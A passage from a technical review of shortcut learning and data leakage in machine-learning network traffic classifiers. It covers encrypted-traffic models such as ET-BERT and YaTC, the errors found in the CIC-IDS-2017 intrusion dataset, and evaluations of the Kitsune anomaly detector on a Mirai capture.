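To measure the effect, Wickramasinghe and colleagues ran 348 experiments in which they hid some of the fields, retrained ET-BERT or YaTC and tested it. Each model had to tell ten websites apart, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10. The experiments used CipherSpectrum and the older CSTNET-TLS1.3, which contains visits to 120 websites, and tried 12 ways of cutting the traffic into samples. With every field available, ET-BERT averaged 0.96 and YaTC 0.90. Without addresses and ports, ET-BERT averaged 0.51 and YaTC 0.62. ET-BERT's accuracy without those fields differed greatly between the datasets, at about 0.70 on CSTNET-TLS1.3 and about 0.33 on CipherSpectrum.

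Hiding the server name had a much smaller effect, lowering YaTC's accuracy by 0.06 and ET-BERT's by 0.01, mainly because the models' inputs often ended before the name appeared. In a final comparison, Wickramasinghe and colleagues prepared the data the way each model's developers had. Randomising all the suspect fields lowered ET-BERT's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.59 and YaTC's from 0.93 to 0.68.

Wickramasinghe and colleagues also tested the claim about patterns in encrypted content. Given only the encrypted bytes, ET-BERT scored 0.12 and YaTC 0.30. Replacing those bytes with random ones of the same length changed neither score, so the content itself contributed nothing. Overwriting every encrypted byte with the same value left ET-BERT at 0.12 but raised YaTC to 0.39. YaTC had been using the length of the content, which encryption doesn't hide, and the length was easier to detect without the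 random bytes.

### One flow on both sides of the split

*The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) found that the way researchers had split their data inflated scores even more. Many studies classify single packets, and most of these had split the packets randomly between training and test sets. One flow can contain hundreds of packets, so for most test packets, the training set included others from the same flow.

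A model can recognise packets from the same flow even if researchers hide the addresses. Each side of a TCP connection picks a random 32-bit starting number and counts upwards from it as it sends data. A packet carries its sender's current count and an acknowledgement of the other side's, so packets from one flow have similar pairs of numbers, out of about 2⁶⁴ possible pairs. TCP timestamps group them in a similar way. The model only has to match a test packet to a flow it has already seen and repeat that flow's label, which it can't do in real use because every flow is new.

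Zhao and colleagues showed this with ET-BERT on all 120 websites of CSTNET-TLS1.3, where guessing would be right less than 1% of the time:

| Packets divided | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 97.4% |
| At random | Sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps randomised in the test set only | 19.5% |
| At random | The same fields removed from both sets, model retrained | 52.2% |
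| At random | Pre-trained weights replaced with random ones before fine-tuning | 97.1% |
| By whole flow | None | 28.0% |

The original model's 19.5% score shows how heavily it relied on these fields. The retrained model recovered to 52.2% by finding other clues. Some of those were probably leaks too, since it did far better than the model tested on whole new flows. ET-BERT's main claimed advantage was its pre-training on unlabelled traffic, but that added only 0.3 percentage points on this test.

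Fine-tuning normally adjusts every weight in a model, which can bury whatever it learned in pre-training. Zhao and colleagues therefore also froze the pre-trained part and trained only a small classifier on top of it. These are the accuracies on single packets from the 120 websites:

| Model | Random split, all weights trained | Split by flow, all weights trained | Split by flow, pre-trained part frozen |
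|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Leakage accounts for only part of the fall from the first column to the second. For the split by flow, Zhao and colleagues cut the training set so that every website had as few examples as the rarest one, while the random split followed ET-BERT's original procedure. A single packet also contains very little information for a model to use. When the models were given several packets from each flow, still with a correct split, netFound reached 90.8%, NetMamba 78.3% and YaTC 77.3%, but only when all their weights were trained.

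Zhao and colleagues pre-trained their own model, Pcap-Encoder, to answer questions about packet headers, such as what the destination address is. It clearly held up best, but it depends on IP addresses. When they removed the addresses, its F1, averaged equally over the 120 websites, fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. A random forest with hand-picked header fields scored higher both with the addresses (78.0%) and without them (39.4%).

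Researchers disagree about whether these addresses are a shortcut. Wickramasinghe and colleagues advise against ever using them, because models overfit to them and because addresses often change, sometimes deliberately to protect privacy. Zhao and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, who may want a classifier for one network. A website's address does give some information about the website, unlike the hardware address of a laboratory computer in the VPN dataset. But a classifier that relies mostly on addresses has to be updated as they change, and its accuracy is little evidence that it could recognise a site that has moved to a new address.

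### What a model can still learn

Two papers from 2026 tested whether traffic still contains useful information without the leaking fields. *ProtoTab* (Huang, Li and Yang, 2026) split its data by flow and removed addresses, temporary ports, session numbers, payloads and fields that depend on the environment, such as the time-to-live value, then fine-tuned four byte-level models again. On CipherSpectrum, NetMamba's F1 fell from 80.1% to 31.6% and YaTC's from 69.3% to 40.0%. On the two older, mostly unencrypted datasets, this change made little difference.

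The low scores might mean that the remaining fields are uninformative. To test this, Huang and colleagues put the fields into a table, with a row for each packet and a column for each field, and trained ordinary boosted trees on it. The trees reached 71.2% on CipherSpectrum. ProtoTab, a neural network designed around such a table, reached 89.3%. Much of its advantage came from the gaps between packets. So the earlier models had failed to learn much of the information available to them, perhaps because a raw byte sequence doesn't mark where each field begins and ends. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test ProtoTab on another network or a later period, so their table may still contain shortcuts.

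Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic*, looked for the remaining information in the payload. They also confirmed that a correct split isn't enough to prevent shortcuts. Even with whole flows held out of training, keeping the addresses and ports raised F1 on CSTNET-TLS1.3 from 60.0% to 85.2% for ET-BERT and from 74.4% to 92.9% for YaTC.

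After masking these fields, they trained their own model, AlignTraffic, which was 90.4% accurate from the first five packets of each flow. Shuffling the payload of the first packet reduced accuracy to 61.1%, while shuffling the other four payloads reduced it only to 89.0%. The first packet contains part of the greeting in which the server agrees on the encryption settings, and some of that greeting is readable. A model can therefore benefit from the payload of an "encrypted" flow without finding any pattern in the encryption. *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025), which evaluated four pre-trained models, also reports a dependence on payload.

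A server's greeting could also be a shortcut if it reflects a software version that the site will soon replace. The shuffling test can't show whether it is. Liu and colleagues also ran an out-of-distribution test on separate industrial data, training AlignTraffic on traffic from one region and testing it in two Chinese cities without retraining. Its F1 was 96.1% in Beijing and 88.7% in Xi'an, compared with 95.4% and 84.0% for the existing industrial system. This is better evidence than any held-out score from a single dataset, although it tests a change of place, not of servers.

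### Ranking the fields before training

Trustee and the masking experiments all start from a trained model. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes searching the dataset instead. Its tool, BiasSeeker, extracts every field from every packet, measures how strongly each field is associated with the label, and gives an expert the highest-ranking fields to inspect.

The measure builds on mutual information, which is how much knowing a field X reduces uncertainty about the label Y:

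I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × log[ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a field value x and a label y. If X and Y are independent, P(x, y) equals P(x) P(y), every logarithm is zero and so is the total. Plain mutual information favours fields with many different values, because these match the labels partly by luck. BiasSeeker therefore uses adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI(X, Y) = [ I(X; Y) − E ] / [ max(H(X), H(Y)) − E ]

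E is the average mutual information over random shuffles of the labels, and H is entropy, the total uncertainty in a variable. AMI is about 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when the match is perfectly one-to-one.

The expert then sorts the suspicious fields into three types, each with its own check:

- **Data-leakage identifiers** are addresses, ports and server names. Experts can recognise them from knowledge of the protocols and how the dataset's creators labelled it.
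- **Relative artefacts** are sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps, whose absolute values identify a session. BiasSeeker replaces each value with a relative one, such as the change since the previous packet, and measures how far the AMI falls.
- **Task-agnostic fields** include window size, checksums and time-to-live, which depend on the environment. BiasSeeker compares a field's distribution for the same class in two datasets.

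For the last check, Wang and colleagues compared recordings of the same apps on a fast, stable connection and on a slow one that lost packets. They measured how much each feature's distribution differed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence was 2.36 for the window size but 0.06 for the length of the TCP data, so a classifier that relied on window size could fail when the connection changed.

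They applied BiasSeeker to 19 public datasets of VPN, malware and app traffic. Addresses and ports ranked near the top in all three tasks. Switching from absolute to relative values reduced the AMI most in the malware datasets, especially for timestamps, and least in the VPN datasets. This variation supports their argument that the same field can be a shortcut in one dataset and harmless in another, and that researchers should examine each dataset before deleting fields.

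Wang and colleagues also masked the suspect fields in six datasets and measured the accuracy of NetMamba and a decision tree. Hiding addresses and ports lowered the accuracy of both models every time. When these fields were replaced with random values, NetMamba's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 78.2% on the ISCX VPN dataset and from 39.1% to 25.5% on a ransomware dataset. Hiding the server name slightly raised NetMamba's accuracy in several cases, which contradicts their claim that it consistently lowered accuracy. Masking the other fields had mixed and mostly small effects.

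Those small effects don't show that the fields are harmless, because Wang and colleagues masked only one group of fields at a time. A model could fall back on the others, as the VPN detector did when it lost three bytes.

### Can a shortcut rank low?

BiasSeeker can only save work if the shortcuts appear near the top of its list. Wang and colleagues argue that they must, because if a model exploits a field as a shortcut, the field's mutual information with the label has to be greater than zero, so it should be among the highest-ranking fields.

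The conclusion doesn't follow, since a value can be above zero and still be lower than a hundred others. The premise is also wrong, because a field may be informative only in combination with another. Suppose an invented dataset has four equally common kinds of flow:

| Sender's operating system | Sender's location | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | Inside the network | Attack |
| Windows | Outside the network | Attack |
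| Windows | Inside the network | Benign |
| Linux | Outside the network | Benign |

Half of the Linux flows are attacks and so are half of the Windows flows, so the operating system alone doesn't predict whether a flow is an attack, and neither does location. Each field has a mutual information of exactly zero with the label and an AMI of zero or just below, so BiasSeeker would put both at the bottom of its list. But a model that combines them will classify all of these flows correctly, and it will fail as soon as someone launches an attack from a Windows machine inside the network.

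The adjustment for chance can also hide a shortcut. If every packet has a different sequence number, the number identifies the packet and therefore its label, so the mutual information is as high as it can be. It stays that high when the labels are shuffled, so E is equally high and the AMI is zero. The AMI treats the numbers as unrelated categories, so it does not capture the fact that neighbouring numbers belong to the same flow, which ET-BERT exploited. Grouping the numbers into ranges, as BiasSeeker does for some numerical fields, can restore the association, but the ranking then depends on the width of the ranges.

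A field that carries no information alone can still improve a model's predictions if it adds information when combined with the other fields the model uses. Checking combinations takes much more computation and data. A hundred fields form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and larger groups need more data for a reliable estimate. BiasSeeker is useful for finding obvious shortcuts early, but a field it ranks low could still be a shortcut.

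## Intrusion detectors trained on the CIC-IDS-2017 dataset

Much of the research on intrusion detection relies on CIC-IDS-2017, a week of staged traffic that the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded in July 2017. The institute released a larger successor the following year. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) report in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets* that the paper introducing both datasets had 3,264 citations by March 2024. The 2017 dataset is also among the most used in research on explainable intrusion detection, according to Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024) in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*. Jacobs and colleagues applied Trustee to two detectors trained on CIC-IDS-2017 that had nearly perfect scores but failed on new traffic.

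### How the institute staged the attacks

The institute built one network for the attackers and one for the victims, and the two communicated over the internet. Software agents on the victims' network produced benign web, email and file-transfer traffic, imitating patterns learned from real people. Monday's recording contains only this benign traffic. On the other four days, the attackers ran attacks at set times, mostly with automated tools. They guessed passwords, scanned for open ports, attacked web pages, controlled infected machines as a botnet and overloaded a web server in denial-of-service (DoS) attacks. Jacobs and colleagues count 13 attacks, but the files use 14 attack labels.

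CICFlowMeter, the institute's tool, turned the captures into about 2.8 million flows with 78 features, such as the flow's duration and the average gap between packets. About 80% of the flows are benign. The number of flows per attack ranges from 11 for Heartbleed to about 230,000 for DoS Hulk, which floods a web server with requests.

### Heartbleed and the size of a reply

Heartbleed exploits a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. In an encrypted connection, one side can send a short "heartbeat" message, which the other side repeats to show that it is still there. Each message includes a number giving its length. An attacker sends a short message with a length that is too large, and a vulnerable server replies with that many bytes. It fills the rest of the reply with whatever is next to the message in its memory, which may include passwords or keys.

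Jacobs and colleagues trained a random forest on 75% of the flows to recognise every attack, and reproduced the published results of over 99% precision and recall. The remaining 25% contained only three Heartbleed flows, and the forest got all of them right. Because the classes were so unequal, Jacobs and colleagues then balanced the training data by randomly duplicating flows from the rare classes, retrained the forest and extracted a surrogate tree. The full tree had 899 nodes. Pruned to three branches, it used these rules:

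1. If the largest packet from the server exceeds about 12,000 bytes, the flow is Heartbleed.
2. Otherwise, if the destination port is 21 or lower, the flow is password guessing against FTP, a file-transfer service.
3. Otherwise, if the destination port is 22, the flow is password guessing against SSH, a remote-login service.

Jacobs and colleagues consider the two port rules likely shortcuts. Ports 21 and 22 are the standard ports for FTP and SSH, so ordinary logins use them too. The Heartbleed rule is harder to classify. The attack steals data through an oversized reply, so the reply's size is at least related to what makes the flow malicious, but the attacker chooses that size and could ask for less.

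When Jacobs and colleagues removed maximum packet size as a feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the Heartbleed flows almost as well. The captures showed that the flows included long waits because the attacker had kept each connection open between heartbeat messages, which Heartbleed doesn't require.

They therefore ran an out-of-distribution test. Using the same attack tool, they recorded 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks but closed each connection as soon as the server had leaked its data. The forest detected none of them, and its F1 for Heartbleed fell from 1.000 to 0.000.

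By the surrogate tree's first rule, the forest should have caught all 1,000 new attacks. They used the same packet sizes as the originals, so their largest replies were about as big. The forest must also have depended on something that the tree left out as redundant, as happened with the VPN detector. A random forest usually spreads its decisions over many features that separate a class equally well, because each of its trees considers random subsets of the features.

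The most obvious explanation is the timing of the server's packets, but the test doesn't isolate timing because closing the connection early also shortens the flow and changes its packet counts. Jacobs and colleagues could have settled the question by altering one feature at a time in the original flows.

The forest had little chance to learn a general rule from the training data. Flood and colleagues found that the attacker had sent exactly 7,920 bytes in 8 of the 11 Heartbleed flows. After they corrected the data, all 11 had this value, because the differences came from faults in the network and the recording. Duplicating such flows adds no variety, and neither does SMOTE, a popular technique that creates artificial samples by interpolating between real ones. When Flood and colleagues applied SMOTE to the corrected flows, every artificial flow had the same value of 7,920 bytes.

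### nPrintML and the time-to-live field

The other detector, nPrintML, uses every bit in the headers of a flow's first five packets as a feature, in place of the 78 features. Each feature is the bit's value, 0 or 1, or −1 if the packet doesn't contain that bit. With 896 bits per packet, this makes 4,480 features. Software then selects and tunes a model. This approach is meant to spare researchers from designing features by hand.

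Jacobs and colleagues reproduced the published F1 of 0.999 and extracted a surrogate tree that matched the detector's predictions, also with an F1 of 0.999. The tree's top branches used bits of the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter that every router lowers by one.

The staging of the attacks explains this. The benign hosts were inside the network where the institute recorded the traffic, while the attackers were outside it, so the attackers' packets had crossed routers. Most attacks also came from a machine running Kali Linux, which starts the counter at 64. The distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which several machines overload a server together, came from Windows 8.1, which starts it at 128. Writing the values in binary shows how two bits can capture both differences. The last column assumes that the packet has crossed two routers:

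| Sender's system | TTL when sent | TTL after two routers |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 64 = 01000000 | 62 = 00111110 |
| Windows | 128 = 10000000 | 126 = 01111110 |

The third bit from the left is 0 in both unchanged values and 1 in both lowered ones, so it shows whether the packet has crossed a router. Among packets that have, the second bit separates Windows from Linux, and therefore the DDoS attack from the others. (Jacobs and colleagues name the same two bits, although they misprint the binary forms of 64 and 128.) Neither bit depends on what the attacks do. An attacker inside the network would send packets with the benign value, and anyone can set a different starting value.

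Removing the TTL bits didn't solve the problem. Jacobs and colleagues set them to −1, retrained the model, removed the next most important features and repeated the process until only the TCP options were left. These optional header fields hold settings such as the largest segment a machine will accept. With these fields alone, nPrintML still had an F1 of 0.990, and the new surrogate trees still separated the classes by single bits.

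Jacobs and colleagues blame the number of features. When a model has thousands of bits as input and the traffic varies little, some bits will match the labels by coincidence. The TCP options may also reveal the sender's operating system, as the TTL does, because different systems set different options. If so, the model was using the same shortcut through a different feature.

### The campus test

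To test nPrintML on another network, Jacobs and colleagues recorded about 12 hours of traffic on the campus network of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They labelled it using alerts from Suricata, the signature-based detector. The test set contained all 1,344 flows that Suricata had flagged as DoS, a random sample of the 9 million it had flagged as port scans, and a random sample of flows that had triggered no alert, which they labelled benign.

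| Class | Flows | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,337 | 0.653 | 0.806 | 0.722 |
| DoS | 1,344 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Port scan | 1,366 | 0.120 | 0.143 | 0.130 |
| Average | | 0.256 | 0.315 | 0.282 |

A program that labelled every flow benign would have had an average recall of 0.333, slightly better than nPrintML's.

Suricata's alerts are imperfect labels, because some of the "benign" flows may be attacks for which it has no signature, and some of its alerts may be false. The test therefore measures how well nPrintML's predictions match Suricata's labels. But labelling errors are unlikely to explain why they matched on none of the 1,344 DoS flows. The campus test also changed the attack tools, the network and the benign traffic together, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to TTL.

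Jacobs and colleagues had expected the model to fail on port scans and wondered why it recognised any. In the surrogate tree, the rule for port scans checked whether one bit of the second packet's TCP options was −1. Whether the bit was 0 or 1 didn't matter, because −1 only meant that there was no second packet.

An attacker scanning a port sends a SYN packet, which asks to open a connection. In the data that nPrint's developers had published, most port scans consisted of only that packet. The original CIC-IDS-2017 captures did not have this pattern, so the shortcut came from how the developers prepared the data. On the campus network, most scanners also sent a second packet to cancel the request, because many half-open connections can trigger the target's defences. This extra packet caused nPrintML to miss the scan.

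The rule may also explain why the model apparently labelled many DoS flows as port scans. A precision of 0.120 for port scans implies that the model applied this label to about 1,630 flows, about 1,430 of them wrongly. At most 260 of the wrongly labelled flows can have been benign, so more than 1,100 must have been DoS flows. These errors would make sense if the target often failed to answer, leaving no second packet. However, these figures conflict with Jacobs and colleagues' own description, in which the model labelled only a few flows as port scans.

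### Errors in the flows and labels

The two detectors had learned how the institute staged its attacks. The dataset also contained errors. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) examined the captures and the source code of CICFlowMeter in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, and traced a large share of the flows to a misunderstanding of TCP.

A TCP connection normally closes after each side has sent a FIN packet to signal that it has no more data to send. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the packets that followed, usually just two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These "TCP appendices", as Engelen and colleagues call them, make up 25.9% of the dataset and about half of some attack classes. When Engelen and colleagues rejoined the appendices to their connections, the number of FTP password-guessing flows fell from 7,934 to 3,984.

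An appendix contains no attack, yet a classifier gets credit for predicting its attack label. Engelen and colleagues found that a random forest distinguished the appendices of different attacks mainly by their header length, packet count, minimum segment size and initial window size. These features depend on the attack tool, so the forest was relying on a shortcut. In some classes, it recognised appendices better than real attack flows.

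The labels also had problems, because the institute had labelled every flow between an attacker and a victim during an attack's time window as that attack, without checking what the flow contained. In two out of three botnet cases, the control server had rejected the infected machine's connection, so no commands were exchanged. Most flows labelled as cross-site scripting or as password guessing on a web page carried no data from the attacker. Some DoS attacks had brought the server down, and the institute also labelled the unanswered connection requests that followed as attacks.

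Engelen and colleagues relabelled such flows as "attempted". The falls in the individual classes add up to about 9,100 flows. Their paper gives 447,362, but this is exactly the number of benign flows that disappeared when they fixed the appendices, so it looks like a mistake. They then trained a random forest on the original data and another on the corrected data, counting attempted attacks as benign:

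| Class | Original flows | Corrected flows | Original F1 | Corrected F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS Hulk | 230,124 | 158,469 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DoS Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 1,742 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 738 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Password guessing on a web page | 1,507 | 151 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 27 | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 12 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| Heartbleed | 11 | 11 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
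| Weighted average of all classes | | | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The weighted average does not show any of these changes because the common classes dominate it. The scores for the smallest classes are also very imprecise. The test set has three Heartbleed flows, so one mistake lowers recall by a third, which may be why this forest did worse on Heartbleed than the one that Jacobs and colleagues trained.

With better labels, the forest sometimes relied on more sensible features. On the corrected data, it began to recognise Slowhttptest by the gaps between packets, which makes sense because the attack ties up a server by sending its requests in slow fragments. The original forest had identified botnet flows by their RST packets, which a machine sends to refuse or cut off a connection, so it had learned to recognise failed connections. After the correction, the absence of RST packets became an important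 sign of botnet traffic. The F1 rose to 0.99, but the new rule is little more informative about botnets than the old one.

Some faults in the dataset could not be fixed. The DoS Hulk tool should have kept the server's connections open for about two minutes, but the version the institute used sent requests to close each one. Engelen and colleagues conclude that the attack was ineffective and that researchers can't use the DoS Hulk class as intended, although it is the largest attack class in the dataset.

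A year later, *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) reported many further errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of both the 2017 dataset and its 2018 successor. *Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset*, by a separate group, found duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and mislabelled attacks. Liu and colleagues rebuilt both datasets. Their published code repairs the captures and reorders the packets, a corrected version of CICFlowMeter extracts the flows, and new scripts label them. They also released the labelling rules, which they had to reconstruct because the institute hadn't published its own.

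### What the corrections left in place

Engelen and colleagues took the higher scores on their corrected data as a sign that the dataset had become more valid. Cleaner labels should help a classifier, but any remaining shortcuts would also raise its scores. Correcting the files can't change which machine launched an attack or which page it targeted, so a classifier could still use those details as shortcuts.

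Flood and colleagues studied these design choices in seven public datasets with more than 65 attack classes. Engelen was also a co-author of this study, as he was of Liu's, so the three audits aren't fully independent. They looked for six warning signs:

- attacks that barely vary
- single features that identify an attack without being related to how it works
- labels whose meaning is unclear
- labels that are wrong
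- attacks that failed, for example because the target port was closed
- variation that comes only from network faults

All seven datasets had some of these problems. In CIC-IDS-2017, every DoS attack targeted the Apache web server's default page. As a result, once Flood and colleagues had set aside errors in flow extraction, 97% of the DoS flows had a total reply size within 1% of 11,595 bytes. No benign flow had a reply of that size.

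A detector needs very little information to do well on such data. LUCID, a well-known neural network for detecting DDoS attacks, uses ten features from each of a flow's first ten packets. Flood and colleagues compared it with a random forest that received only three numbers: the total TCP size, the total packet size and the duration. Both had an F1 of 0.997 on the DoS traffic in CIC-IDS-2017. Most of the remaining errors were failed connections, and without those the forest made no mistakes. LUCID may still be better on more varied traffic, but testing that would require a different dataset.

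They also trained a random forest on one feature at a time to separate each attack from benign traffic. For ten of the twelve classes large enough to test, the best single feature gave an F1 of at least 0.93. A high score doesn't prove that the feature is a shortcut, since an attack might have one reliable sign. The initial TCP window size identified DoS Hulk almost perfectly in the 2018 dataset, but in the 2017 dataset a forest trained on the same feature recognised no DoS Hulk flows. The feature must therefore have reflected how the institute set up the 2018 attack.

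The TTL problem also appears in UNSW-NB15, another popular dataset. Flood and colleagues could separate its attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy using only TTL and the protocol. When they changed these features in the attack flows to look benign, they fooled every model they tested.

D'hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023), in *Castles Built on Sand*, used even simpler detectors. Each model makes a single comparison, such as whether a flow's longest gap exceeds a certain value. They removed duplicate flows and metadata features that could act as shortcuts, then fitted one model to each feature and averaged the outputs of all the models that did better than chance.

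They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen benign flow. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The middle two columns below are for Engelen and colleagues' corrected version of CIC-IDS-2017. The last is for a collection that combines several of the institute's datasets:

| Attack | Best single comparison | Average of comparisons | Average, combined datasets |
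|---|---|---|---|
| DDoS | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.842 |
| DoS | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.905 |
| Password guessing | 0.975 | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Port scan | 0.955 | 0.993 | 0.926 |
| Botnet | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Web attacks | 0.894 | 0.969 | 0.886 |

D'hooge and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections improved the dataset but still call it "trivial" to classify. Because one comparison per feature does this well, a high score is weak evidence of a new neural network's value. Scores fell on the combined datasets, with the largest drop for DDoS. The researchers attribute the lower scores partly to the greater variety of traffic, but they had also removed additional suspicious features from the combined data, so the table doesn't show how much variety alone contributed.

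More varied attacks are easy enough to produce. Flood and colleagues generated new DoS traffic with 60 combinations of web-page size and network speed. In the most uniform group of original DoS Hulk flows, 98% of randomly drawn pairs were nearly identical, compared with 62% in the new traffic. Flood and colleagues recommend testing detectors on a different attack class or dataset than those used in training, because a random split of CIC-IDS-2017 mostly tests a model on near-copies of its training data.

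### Which version researchers use now

Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from 2015 to 2023, mostly from leading security conferences, that used at least one of the seven datasets. Few showed any sign that the researchers had examined the raw captures, and only a couple used corrected data. Many of the papers predate the corrections, but Flood and colleagues argue that even a brief manual check would have revealed labelling errors.

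The corrections are now easy to find. FKIE-CAD's *CIC IDS2017*, an entry in an online catalogue of security datasets, lists the papers by Engelen and Liu alongside the original. But researchers still use the uncorrected version. *On the Impact of Entropy-based Features* (2026) uses all 2,830,743 original flows. *Hybrid Topological Data Analysis and LSTM Networks for Enhanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses the original flows and 78 features, and describes the dataset as a top standard for evaluating modern detectors. *A Hybrid CNN-LSTM Intrusion Detection Framework for Cybersecurity* (2026) also uses the original and enlarges the rare classes with SMOTE, the same technique that added no variety to the Heartbleed flows.

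Other recent work uses corrected versions of the dataset. Campos used four datasets, including the original and Liu and colleagues' corrected version. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected release and also removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This left 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' corrected version, so most of the port scans were evidently duplicates. The study excluded Heartbleed, which had 11 flows.

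## The Kitsune anomaly detector and the Mirai attack

An anomaly detector trains only on benign traffic, so it can't learn shortcuts from attack labels as the CIC-IDS-2017 classifiers did. But its test score still depends on what makes the staged attack stand out, which may not be typical of real attacks. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues introduced a well-known example, Kitsune, in a 2018 paper of the same name. They wanted it to run on a cheap router, so it needs no labels and processes packets one at a time, discarding each one afterward.

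### A packet count that fades

For every packet, Kitsune calculates 23 statistics about recent traffic over each of five time windows, for a total of 115. Four of the 23 are packet counts, eight are means and standard deviations of packet size, three describe the gaps between packets, and eight relate the traffic in one direction to the traffic in the other. Some of the statistics cover all traffic from the packet's sender, and others cover only the conversation the packet belongs to.

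Storing all the packets in every window would take too much memory. Kitsune instead keeps running totals that fade with time. When a packet arrives t seconds after the previous one, the count w becomes

w ← 2^(−λt) × w + 1

The constant λ sets how fast the count fades. Kitsune uses the values 5, 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.01, with which a count halves in 0.2, 0.33, 1, 10 and 100 seconds. Suppose λ is 1 and a device sends one packet per second:

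| Packet arrives at | Old count after fading | New count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 1 |
| 1 s | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 s | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 3 s | 0.875 | 1.875 |

At this rate the count approaches 2. If the device sent six packets per second, the count would fade less between packets and approach 9.2. The count therefore measures the packet rate. For fast traffic it settles near 1.44 × r / λ, where r is the number of packets per second. Kitsune computes the means and standard deviations from totals of the packet sizes and their squares, which fade in the same way.

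### From statistics to an anomaly score

During training, Kitsune groups statistics that rise and fall together and assigns each group to a small autoencoder. This is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrower middle layer, so it has to pick up the regularities of normal data. Unusual input tends to come out wrong. Kitsune measures the difference between the input x and the reproduction y, each with n values, by the root mean squared error:

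RMSE = √[ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / n ]

A final autoencoder takes these errors as input and learns their normal pattern. Its own RMSE is the packet's anomaly score. The simplest way to set an alarm threshold is to take the highest score from the training period. Splitting the work among small autoencoders also raised the speed from about 1,000 to 5,400 packets per second on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer.

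Kitsune's design makes unusually large values very conspicuous. It rescales each statistic so that its training values run from 0 to 1, and keeps that scale after training. The autoencoders can only output numbers between 0 and 1. If a count ranged from 0 to 500 in training and reaches 3,000 during an attack, its rescaled value is 6, so the reproduction will be off by at least 5 whatever the autoencoder has learned.

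### The Mirai capture

Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected devices such as cameras, often by trying factory-set passwords. Its operators used the infected devices for DDoS attacks on prominent targets in late 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) estimates that Mirai had 600,000 infections at its peak.

Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on nine attacks, eight of them on a network of surveillance cameras. For the ninth, they used a Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine devices, including a thermostat, a baby monitor and two doorbells. They infected a security camera with a real sample of Mirai. The capture contains 764,137 packets over 119 minutes, and Kitsune trained on the first 52 minutes.

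Kitsune did well against several other anomaly detectors, but they all received the same 115 statistics as Kitsune, so the comparison could show which algorithm used them best but not whether the task required so many. The only other system in the comparison was Suricata, which is signature-based.

### A rule with one feature

Arp and colleagues tried a much simpler detector in their survey of research errors, which first appeared as *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020). It counts the packets in a sliding ten-second window and applies the boxplot rule, a textbook method for finding outliers. The rule needs only the quartiles Q₁ and Q₃, which enclose the middle half of the counts in clean traffic:

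lower limit = Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

upper limit = Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

If Q₁ were 250 packets and Q₃ were 330, for example, the limits would be 130 and 450. The detector marks packets as malicious whenever the count is outside the limits. On the Mirai capture it did better than Kitsune:

| Detector | AUROC | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | TPR with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
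| Boxplot rule | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Arp and colleagues attribute the result to the sharp change in packet frequency when the attack begins, 74 minutes into the capture. They also noticed that all benign activity seems to stop then, even though the network had a dozen machines. They suspect that individual observations were merged. If ordinary packets after that point are labelled malicious, detectors are scored as correct for flagging them. Jacobs and colleagues describe the malicious part of the capture as benign traffic plus the attack, which also suggests that ordinary packets were labelled malicious.

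Arp and colleagues object that this experiment can't justify a detector with 13 autoencoders, because the boxplot rule needs only one count to detect the attack. The extra complexity slows processing, increases the risk of overfitting and gives an attacker more to exploit. Arp and colleagues don't argue that the boxplot rule would catch Mirai on a real network, where the infection would probably account for a tiny share of the traffic, or that Kitsune can't detect other attacks.

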